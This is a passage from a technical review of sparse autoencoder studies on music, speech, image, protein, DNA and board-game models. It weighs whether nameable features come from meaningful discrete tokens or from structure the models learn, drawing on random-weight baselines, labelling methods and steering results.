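They then filtered the features on held-out clips, counting a feature as active in a clip if it was above zero at any step. They kept features that were active in 1 to 25% of the clips, because rarer features offer too few examples and more common ones seemed too diffuse to interpret. Across all 40 SAEs, 4,697 features passed, of which 4,527 came from MusicGen Large and only 170 from MusicGen Small. Half of the total came from one SAE on layer 2 of the larger model:

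| Dictionary size | Active features per step | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 65,536 | 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 65,536 | 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

For each remaining feature, the researchers took the ten clips that activated it most and looked for what they had in common. Some features matched familiar categories, including taiko drums, hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others were coherent but had no standard name, such as electronic beeps, single sustained notes on various instruments, oscillating bell-like tones, and romantic pop piano with the rigid timing of computer playback. The researchers labelled these eight examples by hand.

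### Why a 20-millisecond token cannot be the unit of explanation

A researcher can name a text feature by reading the tokens on which it is active. This is harder with MusicGen, because each step covers only 20 milliseconds of sound. That is less than one cycle of the lowest note on a bass guitar, and at 120 beats a minute, 25 steps pass between one beat and the next. A listener who hears only a clip that short can hardly tell a guitar from a piano. The delay pattern also mixes tokens from four successive frames into the input at each step, so the input doesn't correspond to any single 20-millisecond stretch.

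Averaging over the clip is a reasonable way around this. It also helps when researchers look for properties chosen in advance. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) trains probes for musical properties on MusicGen Large, and the probes work better on averages over time than on the last position, the usual choice for text.

But the averaging changes what "interpretable" means. A good description of a text feature predicts which tokens the feature is active on, whereas a description in the MusicGen study only has to name something that ten clips share. A feature active at strength 5 for one second of a ten-second clip has the same average as one active at strength 0.5 throughout, and a label based on whole clips can't distinguish them. Properties that last for a whole clip, such as instrument, genre or production style, are the easiest to name this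 way, and nearly all of the eight examples are of that kind.

A label can also describe the clips accurately without describing what the feature detects. Suppose that one EnCodec token encodes the sharp onset of a plucked string and therefore occurs mostly in harpsichord recordings. A feature that detects only that token would have its highest average activation on harpsichord clips, so a labeller would call it "baroque harpsichord".

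The filter doesn't exclude such token detectors. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of all steps, and its occurrences are independent of each other, the share of ten-second clips in which it appears is

$$r = 1 - (1 - p)^{500}$$

If the 2,048 tokens in a codebook are equally common, a detector for one of them has $p = 1/2048$ and is active in about 22% of clips, so it passes. A feature that is active on one step in 1,000 is active in 39% of clips and fails. Tokens in real music tend to repeat within a clip, which lowers both percentages, and many token detectors could still pass.

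The same filter might well remove some of the best-known features on text, such as the apostrophe features that Cunningham's group found, because most 500-token passages of English probably contain an apostrophe. It could remove a MusicGen feature for drums for the same reason, even if the feature was easy to name. The figure of 4,697 is therefore a count of features with a certain frequency, and the number of interpretable features could be higher or lower.

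### Labelling features by ear

Singh and colleagues calculate that labelling 1% of the features in one large dictionary by hand, listening to ten clips for each, would take over 18 hours. They therefore used two automatic labellers. Gemini Flash 1.5, a Google model that accepts sound, generated labels from the ten clips played in a row. Classifiers from Essentia, an audio analysis library, produced up to 18 tags for properties such as genre, mood and instruments. CLAP, a model that maps sounds and descriptions into a shared space, then scored how well each label fit the clips.

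In MusicGen Large, the average CLAP score rose with depth, as the learned-structure account predicts. But CLAP compared each label only with clips where the feature was active, so the label "electronic music" could score well for a feature that responds to one kind of drum machine, even though it would also fit thousands of clips where the feature is inactive. Labels from Gemini Flash 1.5 also scored higher overall than labels from three newer Gemini models. Newer models should describe sound better, so this is some reason to doubt the measure.

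The group also had 80 people judge the labels from Essentia and Gemini, using 400 features for each of the two. For each feature, a participant heard three clips, chose the best of the proposed labels and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. These ratings are hard to interpret because the study had no control with unrelated clips. People might also be fairly confident that "pop" describes what three randomly chosen pop songs have in common.

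Better labelling might reveal features that these tools missed. Even on text, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that, with a new method for labelling features, SAEs steer language models much better than earlier work suggested. For audio, *AR&D* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the features that seem to have a single meaning, writes captions for each feature's most representative clips, and summarizes the captions into a name. The filtering should give cleaner names, but it also means that the share of features with a good name can't be compared with the share in an unfiltered dictionary.

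### Steering the music

A feature's effect on the output can support the feature's name without a labeller. Singh's group generated music from the prompt "Simple melody", then generated it again with the same random seed while adding one feature's dictionary direction to the residual stream. They scaled the direction to the feature's highest activation on its example clips. They used CLAP to measure whether the second version was more similar to those clips than the first version was.

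Across six SAEs on layers 24, 36 and 46 of MusicGen Large, full-strength steering made the music more similar to the examples for 268 of 1,071 features, with a range of 15 to 35% per SAE. A random change to the music might increase similarity about half the time, so steering seems to have usually moved the music away from the examples. It may often have damaged the sound, and weaker steering might have worked for more features, but the group tested only one strength.

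Their listening test is more convincing. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. Each set contained an example of the target feature and three candidates: the original music, the music steered with that feature, and the music steered by the same amount in a random direction. Listeners matched the feature-steered music to the example 66 times out of 100 and chose each of the other two 17 times, so pushing MusicGen in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce the effect. But the features came from the 50 that steered best, so the test shows that some features audibly control the music, but not how many do.

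Steering can also fail because the edit is made at the wrong layer. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) changed the speaking rate of three speech generators without an SAE, using a single direction found by subtracting the average activations for slowed-down speech from those for sped-up speech. A linear probe could predict the rate at nearly every layer, but editing it changed the speech only in a band of layers near the middle. The layer also mattered in MusicGen, where layer 46 had the lowest share of successful edits with either number of active features. A feature that doesn't steer may therefore still represent something. Successful steering also doesn't require an SAE's dictionary, since one direction from averaged activations can steer well.

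### Speech generators that also read text

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, whose transformer is based on the text language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The transformer reads an instruction, then the sentence to be spoken, then speech tokens, each covering 40 milliseconds and taking up one position. These tokens differ from EnCodec's in that a separate model turns them into sound and they are probably "semantic" tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports this inference, noting that the original CosyVoice introduced supervised "semantic" tokens to align speech with language.

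In CosyVoice3, text and speech pass through the same layers and the same SAE, so the two kinds of token can be compared fairly directly. The SAE had 16,384 features, with about 50 active per token. At layer 4, it explained 99.2% of the variance at speech positions and 98.6% at text positions. By layer 20, it explained 82% overall, and 8 percentage points less for speech than for text. The similar results at layer 4 fit the discreteness account, which predicts that an SAE will reconstruct speech tokens about as well as text when each position has one recurring token.

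The features fit that account less well. Koriagin and colleagues called a feature audio if at least 80% of its 20 strongest activations were on speech tokens, and text if at most 20% were. Even at the embedding layer, 43% of the features were neither and responded to a mixture of both. A detector for a single token can't respond to both text and speech, so these features must be something else. Perhaps the SAE had too few features to give each token its own and grouped several together. In layers 16 to 20, 65 to 76% of the features were audio.

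The group labelled features with Gemini 3.0 Pro, which received marked text for text features and one-second clips centered on the active token for audio features. It wrote each label from the five strongest examples. The same model then rated how well the label fit weaker examples of that feature and examples of other features. The group computed the score as Heap's group did for fuzzing, so guessing gives 0.5:

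| Kind of feature | Score at layer 20 | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

This gap is consistent with the token-meaning account, but the labeller also had a much harder task with audio. For text, the active token was marked with brackets, whereas for audio the labeller was given a 25-token clip and told only that the relevant moment was near the middle. Removing the brackets from the text and scoring those features again would show how much of the gap comes from this difference. Any remaining gap could still reflect Gemini's weakness at recognising speech sounds. Gemini also judged its own labels, so its mistakes could have raised the scores instead, as the group acknowledge.

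Some audio features had clear labels that scored perfectly, including the sound "k" and the sequence "ing". Others responded to laughter or to screaming and heavy breathing. One mixed feature responded to the word "middle" in both writing and speech.

A separate experiment tested whether a single feature could identify laughter, emotion or accent from the last token of a speech recording. At the embedding layer, the best feature scored about 0.51, no better than guessing. By layer 12, the scores were 0.92 to 0.93. This looks like strong support for the learned-structure account, since the information becomes concentrated in a single feature only after several layers of processing.

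The data are a problem, though, because the neutral recordings came from one collection and the laughter, emotional speech and accents each came from another. A probe on the full embedding of the last token, which lasts 40 milliseconds, already distinguished accented from neutral recordings with a score of 0.90. So short a sound seems unlikely to reveal an accent that reliably, even if the tokenizer uses earlier context. The probe may have detected how recordings in each collection tend to end, and the single features in later layers may do something similar.

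Koriagin's group also steered three features at layer 20, changing only speech positions. Steering the first raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Steering the second in one direction raised a classifier's probability that the voice was male from 0.63 to 0.94, and steering it in the other lowered that probability to 0.06. Steering the third changed the length of the voiced speech, originally 4.0 seconds, to between 2.8 and 10.6 seconds. These features affect the speech, but what they represent may still come from the text. CosyVoice3 receives the sentence before it produces any sound, so a feature for "k" could follow the spelling, and some of the text features respond to written markers for laughter. Giving the model speech tokens preceded by the wrong sentence would test this. If the "k" feature activated according to the speech regardless of the sentence, its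 source would be the speech tokens.

### Emotion in a speech generator

Du and colleagues studied IndexTTS2, which also generates "semantic" tokens from text. Besides the text, it takes two recordings, one to set the voice and one to set the emotion. They generated 56,000 utterances by combining 400 sentences, 20 voices and seven emotions, and trained a TopK SAE on layer 16. The SAE had 4,096 features, with 32 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 0.129, meaning it explained about 87% of the variance.

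To find features for an emotion, they scored each feature by the share of emotional sentences in which it was active at least once, minus the share of matching neutral sentences in which it was. The six best features for anger all scored 1, so each was active in every angry sentence and in none of the neutral ones. The two sentences in each pair had the same words and voice, so neither words nor voice can explain the difference.

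The recording that sets the emotion can explain the perfect scores, because every angry sentence came with an angry recording and every neutral sentence with a neutral one. The scores suggest that the features represent this recording, which affects the whole sentence, rather than something the model inferred from its speech tokens. The study shows that an SAE can isolate emotion inside a speech generator, but it can't show that the emotion came from the tokens.

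Twenty listeners rated from 0 to 5 how well the steered speech expressed the intended emotion. Steering with the six chosen features scored 3.22, compared with 1.82 for six random features from the same SAE. Steering with the difference between average emotional and average neutral activations scored 3.10, so the SAE gave little advantage in control. An automatic measure of emotional similarity separated the methods much less clearly. For anger, the chosen features scored 0.912 and the random ones 0.892. If automatic measures of music are similarly insensitive, the CLAP scores for MusicGen could hide large differences that listeners would notice.

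One feature raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder without significantly changing duration. Happiness could be steered with one feature, but steering anger and sadness worked better with several. A larger dictionary of 10,240 features improved reconstruction but split the emotions among more features, so the number of features per emotion depends on dictionary size as well as on the model.

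### Musical concepts that no single feature represents

Labelling SAE features one at a time can miss concepts that the model represents, as Lin and Xia (2026) show in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*. They looked for groups of SAE features that together represent chords and keys in MuQ and MusicFM, two music models that produce 25 vectors a second from a recording. They don't describe either model as reading codec tokens, so the study adds no evidence about those tokens.

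Their method relies on transposition, which shifts all the notes by the same amount. They made copies of each recording one semitone apart and trained a separate SAE on each version. At any moment in the music, all the SAEs had to use features with the same numbers. If feature 7 responds to a C major chord in one SAE, feature 7 in the next should respond to the same chord one semitone higher, C sharp major. They then searched the first SAE's dictionary for the direction closest to the second SAE's feature 7. If they found feature 12, it became the successor of feature 7. Repeating this search produces a chain, and because an octave has 12 semitones, a chain of chords should return to its start after 12 steps.

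They found such rings for major and minor chords in both models. Once they knew what one or a few features in a ring responded to, they could name the rest by counting semitones. In MuQ, they also found a ring related to the key of the music, but its features did not stay active throughout a song in the matching key. In B flat major, for example, the matching feature was active on the E flat chord, which is built on the fourth note of the scale.

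Linear probes could also detect whether a chord was built on the first or fifth note of the key's scale, but the SAEs had no matching features. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes were combining other features to get this information. To test this, they estimated the key from a weighted sum of the chord features' activations, with fixed weights. With MuQ, this gave the right key for 64% of 5,434 recordings, compared with about 4% for guessing among 24 keys. Much of the information about key is therefore spread across the chord features.

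The MusicGen method would probably miss a feature like the one for E flat in B flat major. The ten clips that activate it most strongly would share a key but could differ in instrument, genre and tempo, so few listeners would notice the shared key. None of the eight hand-labelled MusicGen features represents a chord or a key. This may be because MusicGen represents keys in a similarly distributed way, or because the averaging and the labelling made features for instruments and styles more likely to be found.

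### How strongly the results count against the token-meaning account

Only in the MusicGen study do the features have neither text nor mostly nameable tokens to draw on during the analysis:

| | Singh and colleagues | Koriagin and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | MusicGen | CosyVoice3 | IndexTTS2 |
| **Audio tokens** | EnCodec, a reconstruction-only codec | Probably "semantic" | "Semantic" |
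| **Other input during analysis** | None | Instruction and sentence | Sentence, and recordings for voice and emotion |
| **What the label or score covers** | A ten-second clip | A one-second clip or marked text | A whole sentence |
| **Random comparison** | Random steering direction | None | Randomly chosen SAE features |
| **Random-weights baseline** | No | No | No |

The MusicGen features count against the strong form of the token-meaning account, in which people can name SAE features only if they can name the tokens. They leave open the weaker claim that nameable tokens make features easier to name, because nobody has labelled features from a text model in the same way. Text might also have helped MusicGen indirectly, because the written descriptions in its training made it useful for the model to distinguish harpsichords from pianos. This explanation is less likely for a feature such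 as single sustained notes, which descriptions of music seldom mention.

Without a random-weights baseline, it is also unclear how much MusicGen's training contributed. Heap's group found that randomized text transformers can score well on naming, and a randomized MusicGen would still receive tokens from a trained codec. Ye's classifiers showed that EnCodec's own vectors carry some information about genre and instruments. A token detector's average over 500 steps measures how often its token occurs in a clip, and this frequency alone might be enough to group harpsichord recordings.

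A simpler baseline would use no transformer. For each of MusicGen's 8,192 tokens, researchers could find the ten clips in which it is most common and give them to the same labellers. If these labels fit as well as those for SAE features, averaging over clips would explain the nameable features without any learned musical concepts. Label scores rise with depth, which is some evidence against this explanation because a token's frequency in a clip doesn't depend on the layer. Three differently configured SAEs on layer 36 of MusicGen Large also each found a feature for distorted rock, which is further evidence against it. But two SAEs on layer 2 both found a feature for string orchestras, so at least some nameable features exist very close to the input.

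The low yield is weak evidence in the other direction. Only about 0.6% of the features in the MusicGen Large dictionaries passed the filter, but the yield varied widely while the tokens stayed the same, so most of this variation must come from the model, the SAE settings and the filter. MusicGen Small yielded only 170 features, about a twenty-seventh as many as MusicGen Large, from dictionaries half the size. On layer 2 of MusicGen Large, changing the dictionary size and the number of active features raised the yield from 12 to 2,344.

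## Evidence from continuous inputs and from other small alphabets

Every input to MusicGen is a sum of vectors from a fixed list, so its nameable features can't show whether SAEs need such a list, but speech and image models with continuous input can. Models of proteins, DNA and board games help test whether SAEs need tokens that are meaningful on their own. These models use a very short list of tokens, most of which mean little individually, but biologists and chess players have already named many of the patterns they form. Researchers can therefore check SAE features against those patterns, which is much harder with codec tokens.

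### Speech models without input tokens

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on all 12 encoder layers of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. HuBERT takes a waveform as input and Whisper takes a spectrogram, so the vectors that enter their transformers almost never repeat exactly. The training data covered speech, music and everyday sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame.

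Some of the features were easy to name. In HuBERT's layer 11, one feature was active at the start of speech and another at the end. Single features in both models detected laughter, sighs and sneezes, and one in HuBERT's layer 4 detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. The group found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds. Their automatic labeller produced the labels "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but it labelled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", because its captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. These features, like the edges that early SAEs found in images, show that nameable features don't require discrete input.

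According to the group, more than half of the features recur when a new SAE starts from different random values. They count two features as the same if the frames that activate both make up more than half of the frames that activate either. Converted to shares of the 6,144 features, their figures for HuBERT are:

| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
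| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Of the layers shown, only layers 10 and 12 have shares above one half on speech, and only layer 10 does on music. The group report no such comparison for Whisper. Features that were never active count toward the total, so a layer with many of them has a lower share.

Even so, the rise with depth is informative. Near the input of a text model, where vectors repeat, a large enough SAE should find the same token detectors every time. HuBERT has no repeating vectors there, and its early features mostly don't recur. By layer 10 most features do, as we would expect from the learned-structure account. But HuBERT's training may reintroduce discreteness, because the model learns by predicting a cluster number for each hidden frame. Its later layers therefore have to sort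 sounds into a finite list of classes, which could explain part of the stability. Whisper also has discrete targets, because it learns from transcripts.

To test for speech sounds, Aparin's group labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In the last layer, at least one active feature had the right label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because dozens of features can be active at once and wrong labels aren't penalized. Removing features better shows how the models encode speech sounds. To make the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognizable to a classifier, the group had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary. The other vowels remained recognizable until more than 27% were removed. The features therefore separate vowels to some extent, but the information about a single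 vowel is spread across more than a thousand of them.

Steering worked well in Whisper, which sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. The group trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE features, then shifted the 100 most predictive features in the opposite direction. Across three collections of non-speech sound, false detections fell from 37% to about 11% on average, while the share of words that Whisper got wrong in real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A baseline steering vector lowered false detections only to about 22%. When the SAE edit was three times as strong, Whisper got 98% of words wrong.

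The group also tried EnCodec and dropped it. An SAE on the last layer of its encoder used only about as many features as the vector has entries, which the group took as a sign that it had not learned a sparse representation. The SAEs on HuBERT and Whisper used at least twice as many features as entries. EnCodec's commitment loss had already pulled its vectors toward the codewords, so if SAEs mainly needed vectors close to a finite list, EnCodec should have been easier than HuBERT or Whisper. The group reports this single attempt without scores, but the result agrees with the poor sparsity that Paek's group found for EnCodec.

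### Accurate prediction without interpretable features

In continuous models, as in discrete ones, a close fit to the activations doesn't guarantee features that people can interpret. Batra and colleagues examined seven audio encoders that developers reuse without further training. Besides SAEs, they trained transcoders, which use one layer's sparse features to predict the next layer's vector rather than reconstruct the same layer's. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but in the encoder they call Whisper-S, they found no routes between layers that were specific to a single class of sound. Across all pairs of layers, the correlation between explained variance and feature specificity was only 0.123, so one measure accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

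The encoders also differed in how many SAE features they spread the evidence for a label across. CLAP-HTSAT, which was trained to match recordings with written descriptions, used about eight on average. Speech encoders used more, and those features also tended to respond to several unrelated things. All of these encoders take continuous sound, so discrete input can't explain the difference. The training objective is a more likely cause, since written descriptions often name the same sounds as the labels. So text, which may have helped make features nameable in MusicGen, can do so even in a model that doesn't take text as input.

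When Batra's group added noise to the recordings, Whisper-S's vectors kept nearly the same direction overall, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped being active. The classifier's score fell more than it did with any other encoder. A feature that recurs in every SAE may therefore still stop being active when a recording is noisy.

### Image patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. Patches rarely repeat exactly, so these models also lack the recurring inputs that text models receive. In 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues analyzed about 6,600 SAE features from all layers of vision transformers. The features progressed from low-level patterns in early layers to recognizable content in later ones, which fits the learned-structure account.

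The group also found specialized features for curves and for positions in the image. The position features may partly depend on discreteness. Vision transformers usually add a fixed vector for each location, and that vector recurs in every image, so an SAE could detect it much as it detects a token. Curves have no such vector. The token-meaning account is harder to test with images, because a patch can be large enough to show something a person can name.

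### Twenty amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Protein language models such as ESM-2 treat each amino acid as a token and learn by predicting hidden ones from the rest of the chain.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have reviewed. These annotations mark binding sites, for example, and domains, which are sections of a protein with a characteristic structure or function. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score for some annotation exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. As baselines, Simon and Zou used ESM-2's own neurons and a copy of the model in which they had shuffled the values within each set of weights:

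| | SAE features, trained model | Neurons, trained model | SAE features, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different annotations matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

(These are the preprint's figures. *From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, mentions 2,309 features for ESM-2.)

The shuffled model had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, so twenty recurring tokens were enough to produce token detectors, as the discreteness account predicts. But features for sites and domains appeared only after training. No other study separates the discreteness and learned-structure accounts as clearly.

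The scoring is generous in that it measures precision by amino acid but recall by whole domain. One feature was active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain of the test set, so its recall was 1 under this scoring but 0.011 when counted by amino acid. This can't explain the gap, because the shuffled model was scored the same way and still matched nothing. Simon and Zou also tried fewer SAE settings on the shuffled model (6 per layer, compared with 20), but that is unlikely to explain the difference between thousands of matches and none.

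Steering showed a similar division within the trained model. Simon and Zou took three features that were active on the amino acid glycine when it occurred at every third position, as it does in collagen. They turned these features up on a single glycine in a short sequence where the amino acid three places later was hidden, and the predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position too. When they instead turned up the three features that best matched glycine in general, the prediction changed only at the edited position. The general features behaved like token detectors, while the periodic features carried a pattern that ESM-2 also used elsewhere in the chain.

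Swiss-Prot's annotations cover only a minority of the features, so Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of them. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. But Claude also received database information about each protein, and the test used only the feature's highest activation in that protein. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family without identifying the amino acids that activate the feature, much as a label for a MusicGen feature can fit a clip without identifying the sound that activates it.

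Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found similar features in ESM-2. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* reports features for particular protein families, such as NAD kinases, and for functions such as smell and taste. Some of their SAEs worked on vectors for whole proteins, and many of those features matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. SAE features were more interpretable than neurons throughout. This supports SAEs as a method but doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because the neurons belong to the same trained model. However, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) warn in *ProtSAE* that a single feature often mixes several concepts, and they use annotations during training to separate them.

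Amino acids have some meaning on their own. Each has known chemical properties, so "glycine" means more to a biochemist than "token 417" does to a listener. But no amino acid means "binding site", so the strong form of the token-meaning account fails here as well. Features are also easier to name in proteins because biologists already recognize many domains by sequence patterns that recur across species, and learning these patterns should help a model fill in missing amino acids. Nobody has a comparable catalog of the patterns in codec tokens.

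### Four nucleotides

DNA has an even smaller alphabet of four nucleotides. The paper on Evo 2, a genomic language model, reported an SAE feature for prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. With its activations grouped into regions, it reached an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A neural network classifier based on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

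That is a good result for a feature that nobody trained to find viruses, especially since a single nucleotide can't reveal whether DNA is viral. But it is weaker evidence for learned structure than the ESM-2 results. Viral DNA often differs from its host's in how frequently short sequences occur, and a network with random weights might preserve some of that difference. Ruling this out would require a comparison with a randomized Evo 2.

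### Chess and Othello

In board games, unlike in music or biology, the situation behind the tokens can be described completely and exactly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained from scratch to predict moves, one in Othello and one in chess, with no prior knowledge of language or the rules. An Othello token gives the square where a player places a disc, and the chess model takes standard notation as input, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Neither model is given the board position. "Nf3" means that a knight moved to the square f3, but whether it is still there ten moves later depends on the moves played since.

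The group trained SAEs on layer 6 of each model and scored them in two ways. For *coverage*, they took each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the single feature that best predicted it, and averaged these best F1 scores. For *reconstruction*, they used 1,000 games to find features that predicted some fact with at least 95% precision, then tried to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games from those features alone. The best results were:

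| | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained weights | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are more informative than the coverage scores, especially in Othello. If discs of one color cover a square in a quarter of all positions, an always-active feature gets an F1 score of 0.4 for that square, so a coverage of 0.52 is less impressive than it looks. Such a feature could never reach the 95% precision that reconstruction requires, and the random models fail almost completely on reconstruction.

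Recurring tokens alone therefore gave the SAEs very little information about the board. The trained chess model also had features for situations that no move describes, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. These results support the learned-structure account and count against the strong form of the token-meaning account. But many other features in the trained models only reflected which tokens were present, and the linear probes show that the SAEs missed much of what the models had learned.

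Karvonen's group took activation vectors only from the token just before White's move, which probably lowered the random chess model's scores. In chess notation, this token is presumably the same character every time, so detecting it provides no information about the game. Any such information in the random model's activations had to come from earlier tokens, through untrained attention layers. In Othello, the current token is the opponent's last move, which provides some information, and the random model scored slightly better there.

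### Why random weights look better on text

Heap and colleagues found much smaller differences between trained and random transformers on text. They suggest that this is because the sparse structure of language corresponds to meaning. A concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, and a random network that keeps the rare word distinct also keeps the concept distinct. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single token marks it. A random chess model may preserve the sparse structure of its input, but that structure doesn't correspond to the concepts players use.

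This explanation combines two of the accounts. Discreteness provides the sparse structure, and the meaning of the tokens determines whether people can name the result. If this is right, codec tokens should behave more like chess moves than like words, apart from the few that listeners can name.

Differences in scoring could also account for part of the gap. Heap's group had a language model describe whatever a feature responded to, so a detector for the word "hand" could score well. Karvonen's group fixed the list of board facts in advance, so a detector for the move "Nf3" gets credit only to the extent that the knight tends to stay on f3. The ESM-2 results show how much this choice matters. The shuffled model had hundreds of amino-acid features, which a language model could have described accurately, yet it scored zero against the annotations for sites and domains. To separate the effects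 of data and scoring, researchers could have a language model describe the random chess model's features, and test random text models against grammatical annotations fixed in advance.

Music would allow an equally strict evaluation of a codec transformer. Digital scores specify which notes and instruments sound at every moment, so nobody would have to describe 20-millisecond sounds by ear. Researchers could synthesize recordings from these scores and encode the recordings with EnCodec. They could then measure how well SAEs trained on MusicGen and on a randomized copy of it cover the notes, chords and instruments, allowing for the delay between codebook levels.
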